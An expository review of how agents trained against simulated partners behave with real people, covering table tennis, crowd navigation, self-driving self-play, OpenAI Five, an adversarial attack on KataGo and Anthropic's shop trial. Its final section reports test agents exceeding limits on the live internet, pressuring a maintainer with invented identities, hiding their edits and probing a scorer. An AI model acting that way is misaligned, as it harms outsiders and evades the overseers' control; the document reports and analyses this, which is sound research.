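Beating someone at least once is a lenient standard when the two play several matches. A robot with a 40% chance of winning each match would win at least one of three 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Ace won a third of its matches against one of the seven players and half against another. It won every match against Miyuu Kihara, currently ranked 26th in the world among women, and Miu Hirano, who was once ranked fifth. Official umpires from outside the company attended matches against four of the eight players, including these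 two.

All eight were facing Ace for the first time, so they had little chance to look for weaknesses. One of them, Shiomi, returned three weeks later. She had won a quarter of her matches in the first session and won none in the second.

This progress can't be credited to the updated shots alone, because between the two sets of matches the team also enlarged the network, improved the physics models, fitted stronger motors and sped up the detection of the ball. Ace reacted much faster than elite players from the beginning, with a delay of about 20 milliseconds between seeing and acting, compared with roughly 230 for them. John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, told O'Brien (2026), in *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, that a human with two eyes has little chance against Ace's many cameras. A robot this fast can still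 play well despite some wrong expectations about its opponent, because it has time to correct them after the opponent hits the ball.

Sony AI's team also found an error in its simulated physics, but only once the robot played stronger opponents who hit hard enough to expose it. The model overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so simulated balls dropped sooner than real ones. Smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew past the end of the real table. Modelling people better can therefore reveal situations where the physics has to be accurate but nobody has checked it.

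### Pedestrians who always step aside

In table tennis, the simulated person can be little more than a series of incoming shots. A pedestrian, however, responds continuously to the robot, and the robot can learn to exploit those responses.

Simulated pedestrians often follow a rule called ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), in which any two walkers on a collision course each do part of the swerving. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes a common test in which these pedestrians start at random points on a circle with a four-metre radius and walk to the opposite side, so their paths cross in the middle, where the robot also has to get through.

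Suppose a robot's reward function deducts 2 points for the two-second delay of letting someone pass and 50 points for a collision. If the simulated pedestrians always step aside in time, the robot loses no points by walking straight at them, so it learns never to yield. Now suppose that a fraction q of real people are looking at their phones and don't step aside. Walking straight ahead then loses 50q points on average, so yielding is better once q exceeds 4%. The robot can't learn this in the simulator, where q is zero.

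One remedy is to make the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians. They still avoid one another, but the robot has to do all the avoiding between itself and them. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) trained robots both ways and tested each with both kinds of pedestrian. These are the shares of simulated trials in which the robot reached its goal:

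| Trained with pedestrians who | Tested with pedestrians who ignore the robot | Tested with pedestrians who react to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the robot | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| React to the robot | 50.5% | 99.1% |

When pedestrians ignored the robot, the one trained with pedestrians who reacted to it collided with someone in 49.5% of trials, compared with 2.9% for the one trained with pedestrians who did not react. These figures are averages over three training runs per condition, and the difference is far too large to be chance. Training with pedestrians who ignored the robot did not lower its success rate with those who reacted. Similarly, assistants trained with a fine-tuned simulated user also did well with a role-played one.

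A success rate doesn't show how long the robot took, however, and the likely cost of training while invisible is too much caution. A robot that has never met anyone who makes way has no reason to count on it. Suppose people walk through a doorway at random moments, λ per second on average, and never pause for the robot, which needs a gap of T seconds. Its average wait for a large enough gap is

(e^(λT) − 1 − λT) / λ.

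If one person comes through the doorway every two seconds on average and the robot needs a four-second gap, it waits about 9 seconds. If the doorway is twice as busy, it waits about 50 seconds. A person in the same position would edge forward until somebody let them through. The robot can't learn to do this in training, because simulated people who can't see it never respond to edging forward. If it hangs back, real people may not realise that it is waiting to pass, and they have no reason to stop.

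Training with both kinds of pedestrian may avoid both problems, provided the robot can tell which kind it is facing, for example by noticing that someone has slowed down. *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies* (2021) trained a robot among simulated pedestrians who avoid collisions in several different ways. This method had a higher success rate than the methods it was compared with, both in a simulator and on an actual robot.

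Researchers can also use recordings of real crowds. *A comparative evaluation of machine learning methods for robot navigation* (2020) placed a virtual robot among people filmed by security cameras in Grand Central Station in New York. A robot trained by reinforcement learning was among the fastest and had significantly fewer collisions. The recorded people move realistically but can't react to the robot. In the station, people would have avoided some of the collisions by stepping aside. The recording also can't show whether the robot would have startled or annoyed them.

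A trial with real pedestrians has to measure more than collisions, because a robot that never yields can look safe if people always get out of its way. Counting how often people swerve or stop would reveal this. Comparing the robot's travel time with a person's on the same route would show whether the robot is too cautious.

### Three kinds of simulated traffic

Developers of driving agents face the same choice of training counterparts. They can replay recorded traffic, program other cars with rules, or let the agent drive among copies of itself.

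Replayed cars follow the paths that real drivers took, whatever the agent does. If the agent brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind keeps going and hits it. An agent trained in this traffic can learn where people usually drive, but not how they respond to it. For example, it can't learn that drivers often make room for a merging car, because a replayed driver makes room only if the original one did.

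Rule-based cars do respond. A widely used rule, the intelligent driver model (IDM), sets a car's acceleration to

a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front, s* the gap it aims for, and a its maximum acceleration. At equal speeds, s* is typically two metres plus the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds, so a car at 10 metres per second aims for a gap of 17 metres. Suppose that its target speed is 15 metres per second and a is 1, and that the agent cuts in 8.5 metres ahead at the same speed. The rule gives 1 − 0.2 − 4 = −3.2, so the car brakes firmly, at 3.2 metres per second squared.

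The simulated driver gives way every time and is never distracted. An agent trained in such traffic can learn to cut in anywhere, for the same reason that a robot learns to walk straight at pedestrians who always step aside.

In self-play traffic, the other cars are copies of the agent, so they improve along with it and produce harder situations without anyone having to design them. But the copies can learn conventions that people don't share. Where a parked lorry leaves room for only one car, they might learn that the faster car always goes first. This convention works among copies but fails when the other driver is a person who got there first and expects to go.

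### Self-play on a large scale

GIGAFLOW, by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), is the best-known example of large-scale self-play for driving. It trained one policy to control cars, cyclists and pedestrians without any human driving data. According to *SHRED* (2026), the simulated road users differ mainly in the settings given to this shared policy, and they all follow the same simplified physics. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that the training took place entirely on synthetic maps.

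GIGAFLOW's agents drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or driving off the road). But they were driving among copies of themselves, as *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out. Like a Hanabi agent's score with its own training partner, the figure doesn't show how they would do among people.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* also reports an attempt to build on this approach using different software, with the long-term aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting agents didn't perform as well as GIGAFLOW's, so the researchers examined which traffic rules the agents had learned and where they drove differently from people, which a count of incidents wouldn't show.

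*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this difference from human driving as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, since an agent that only maximises its reward may be unpredictable to the people around it. The method uses a large model trained on human driving to reward the agent for moving as a person might, similar to the penalty that kept Diplomacy agents close to human play. Human-Regularized PPO (2024) uses a small set of human demonstrations for the same purpose.

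*TerraZero* objects that this ties the agent to the situations in the recordings, when the advantage of self-play is that it can go beyond them. *SHRED* uses no human data and instead diversifies the simulated road users by giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own physics, rewards and goals. That should produce more varied encounters. But a pedestrian that learns alongside cars has a strong incentive to keep out of their way, so the cars might again learn to rely on pedestrians doing so.

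### How much a little human data helps

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares self-play agents trained with and without recordings of human driving. These are some of its results in IDM traffic, where a higher score is better:

| Maps used in training | Human driving data | Score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.296 | 42.8% |
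| 10 | 30 minutes | 0.432 | 33.1% |
| 10 | 3 hours | 0.371 | 37.3% |
| 100 | None | 0.577 | 28.9% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 0.661 | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 0.629 | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | None | 0.842 | 5.8% |
| 50,000 | None | 0.893 | 3.8% |

For agents trained on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by about two fifths. Adding three hours helped less, which may be due to differences between training runs. An agent trained on 1,000 maps without human data did far better than one trained on 100 maps with some human data. Overcooked agents similarly benefited from practising in many kitchens.

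However, this traffic is a poor test of whether human data makes an agent easier for people to drive with. IDM cars give way to the car in front no matter how strangely it drives, so an agent gains little from being predictable. A second set of scores, labelled HR (presumably for human replay), ranks the agents in the same order. But if those cars do follow recorded human paths, they don't respond to the agent at all, so this test would have the same weakness.

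All these driving results come from simulation. Researchers can isolate the effect of replacing simulated drivers with people by having live drivers share the simulated road with the agent, using a steering wheel and pedals. Nobody can get hurt, and the simulated physics stays the same, as in Gran Turismo Sophy's races. They can measure the effect of real-world physics separately by driving a real car on a closed track among vehicles that follow the simulator's script.

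## Released systems and incident reports

Releasing an agent to the public exposes it to far more people than any experiment does, and they can keep looking for weaknesses and tell one another what works. A weakness that comes up by chance in one game in a thousand would probably not appear in a short match, but it would have a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once in 7,000 public games (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰⁰).

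Finding out what caused the weakness is harder, because there is rarely a comparison group, such as a second agent that trained with different counterparts and then dealt with the same people. Companies also rarely publish how they trained a product, so outsiders can't check whether an odd behaviour came from the counterparts used in training.

### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one character, called a hero, try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that learned the game by self-play. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The program varied the heroes and the items they bought to prepare the agent for the variety of human play. By April 2019, the agent had played the equivalent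 of about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI (2019).

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. Five days later, OpenAI let anyone play against it online, partly to find out whether people could exploit it. Players had already beaten an earlier one-on-one version. OpenAI reported that people played that version more than 1,000 times at a public event, and that one successful trick was to lead a growing crowd of computer-controlled soldiers on a chase. Irpan (2019) predicted that someone would find a trick that worked against OpenAI Five too.

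From 18 to 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot and won 42. OpenAI's count of the bot's wins includes 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without these, the bot won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) also reports that 29 teams shared the 42 wins and that one team won ten of them. The other 28 teams won 32 games between them, so at least 24 of them won only once. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes the ten wins as a streak. Such a streak is unlikely to be luck, since even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. The agent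 didn't learn during the event, so a team could keep using whatever had worked.

A press account, *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, describes how a human team beat the bots by spreading out across the map, avoiding group fights and attacking buildings, often using invisibility to escape. The account is second-hand, but it fits Berner and colleagues' observation that the agent relied heavily on large group fights. Because the agent trained against versions of itself, it may seldom have met a team that avoided such fights.

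This link to self-play is an inference, and other causes are possible. Handwritten rules controlled some of the agent's decisions, such as what to buy. In the press account, OpenAI's Greg Brockman called these rules a clear weakness that more training wouldn't change. The OpenAI developer nadipity told players on Reddit that the agent was also far from using all the information available about the game. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* had already described the trouble with invisibility in an earlier version of the agent.

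The average team played only two or three games, so the 99.0% mostly reflects games against people with little practice against the agent. OpenAI later trained a second agent by self-play from scratch, and it beat the first in over 98% of games. The second agent wasn't ready in time for the public event, so nobody knows whether the team with ten wins could have beaten it too.

People could also play on the agent's side, although it had trained only with copies of itself as teammates. OpenAI was surprised at how well this worked, and testers said they felt supported. One of them, the Dota presenter Sheever, joked that a teammate had sacrificed itself for her because it assumed she knew what she was doing, "and then obviously I didn't". An agent that had learned to rely on teammates as skilled as itself might behave like this, but one anecdote isn't enough to establish that this was the reason.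 The testers' comments also don't show how much better the mixed teams would have done with an agent trained to work with people.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo, a free Go program published in 2019, for years before Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to look for a weakness in it. As far as they know, nobody had previously exploited the weakness it found, which is KataGo's most serious. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

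The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, at least when KataGo didn't look ahead. The team blocked this attack with a simple rule and trained another adversary, which won by leading KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture.

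This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays far better than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. But it loses to human amateurs, so it isn't better than KataGo at Go in general.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Playing online without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make the game hopeless for him. Other people have since beaten several other strong Go programs this way.

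KataGo at best approximates a minimax policy, so the minimax guarantee doesn't apply to it. Self-play corrects weaknesses that the agent's copies happen to exploit. If neither copy tries to capture a large ring of stones, misjudging one doesn't lose games, so training doesn't correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues argue that self-play generally tends to remove the exploits that are easy to discover and leave the ones that are hard to discover.

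In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. This resembles the varied starting situations that helped Overcooked agents. It stopped the original adversary, but not later ones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) continues the tests with newer networks:

| KataGo network | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
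|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New, with a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | New, using rings | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because KataGo is harder to beat when it searches more. With the defence in place, Wang and colleagues needed about 50% more computing than for the original adversary, and still won less than half their games against the May 2023 network. They consider it plausible that much more training of this kind would make exploiting KataGo take a prohibitive amount of computing.

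The missing positions may be only part of the explanation, because KataGo's network may also be poor at recognising whether a long chain of stones forms a closed loop. Other programs share the weakness, but they also learned by self-play, so this fits both explanations. Training on ring positions helped, but the later defeats show that this amount of training didn't make KataGo reliable at judging them.

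KataGo's years of public use also show that a lack of reported weaknesses is little evidence that a program has none. Most people who play a Go program are trying to play well, so they are unlikely to try the moves that set up this trick, because those moves look bad.

### A simulated shop and a real one

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, tests whether a language model can run a simulated vending machine over a long period. The model must order stock, set prices and keep enough cash. Each task is easy, but performance often deteriorates over a long run. In the original version, the customers never speak, and a formula determines how much they buy based on factors such as price and weather.

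In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The customers, nearly all employees, could message the model. After one asked for a tungsten cube, others made similar requests, and the shop began to stock metal cubes and sold some below cost. Customers also talked the model into giving them discount codes, lower prices and free goods, and the shop lost money.

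The simulated customers could only buy or not buy, so they couldn't do any of this. These employees also didn't behave like the overly cooperative simulated users described earlier. But Vending-Bench is a test that the model hadn't trained on, so the losses show what the simulation left out, not how well behaviour learned with simulated customers carries over to real ones.

Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, but the trial had no differently trained model for comparison. As shopkeeper, Claude may also have lacked suitable tools or been bad at business. Models also get worse over long runs with simulated customers, so some of the mistakes may have had little to do with people. And employees who know they are in an experiment may push harder than ordinary shoppers for free items such as metal cubes.

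In a later phase, Anthropic used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The shop's finances improved, although customers could still talk the models into poor decisions. Because these all changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the models alone.

Simulated shops have also become more demanding. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor to Vending-Bench that runs for a simulated year, and a version in which several agents compete. The competitive version adds counterparts that respond to the agent, but these are still programs.

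### Agents under test that acted on real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new AI models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. In July 2026, it gave agents a security challenge set in a simulated network, along with access to the real internet. It had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

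Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do this again, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

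AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. It describes the evidence so far as mixed. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, it is also uncertain to what extent the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

Habits learned in training might have contributed. An agent that has practised mainly on invented networks, where everyone it meets is part of the exercise, may have learned to treat any person as another obstacle. This is an inference, since AISI's account doesn't describe how either model was trained.

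According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete a hard task and kept looking for a way to do it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended limits. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had specifically told them not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people.

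The agent may also have recognised that the maintainer was real and carried on anyway. When someone publicly challenged its proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The edits suggest it was trying to avoid detection, but it would have had the same reason to hide from a simulated defender, so they don't show whether it believed the setting was real.

OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, and Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. METR, a research organisation that examined the Hugging Face attack, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests the agents were responding to the test itself, but it doesn't show whether they thought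 the company's systems were part of it.

Incident reports usually count only the cases that somebody noticed. AISI's is more informative than most because its staff reviewed all 122 runs after a security alert and published the total. But the account comes from AISI itself, which ran the test and, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, declined an interview. AISI plans an independent review with METR and is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.
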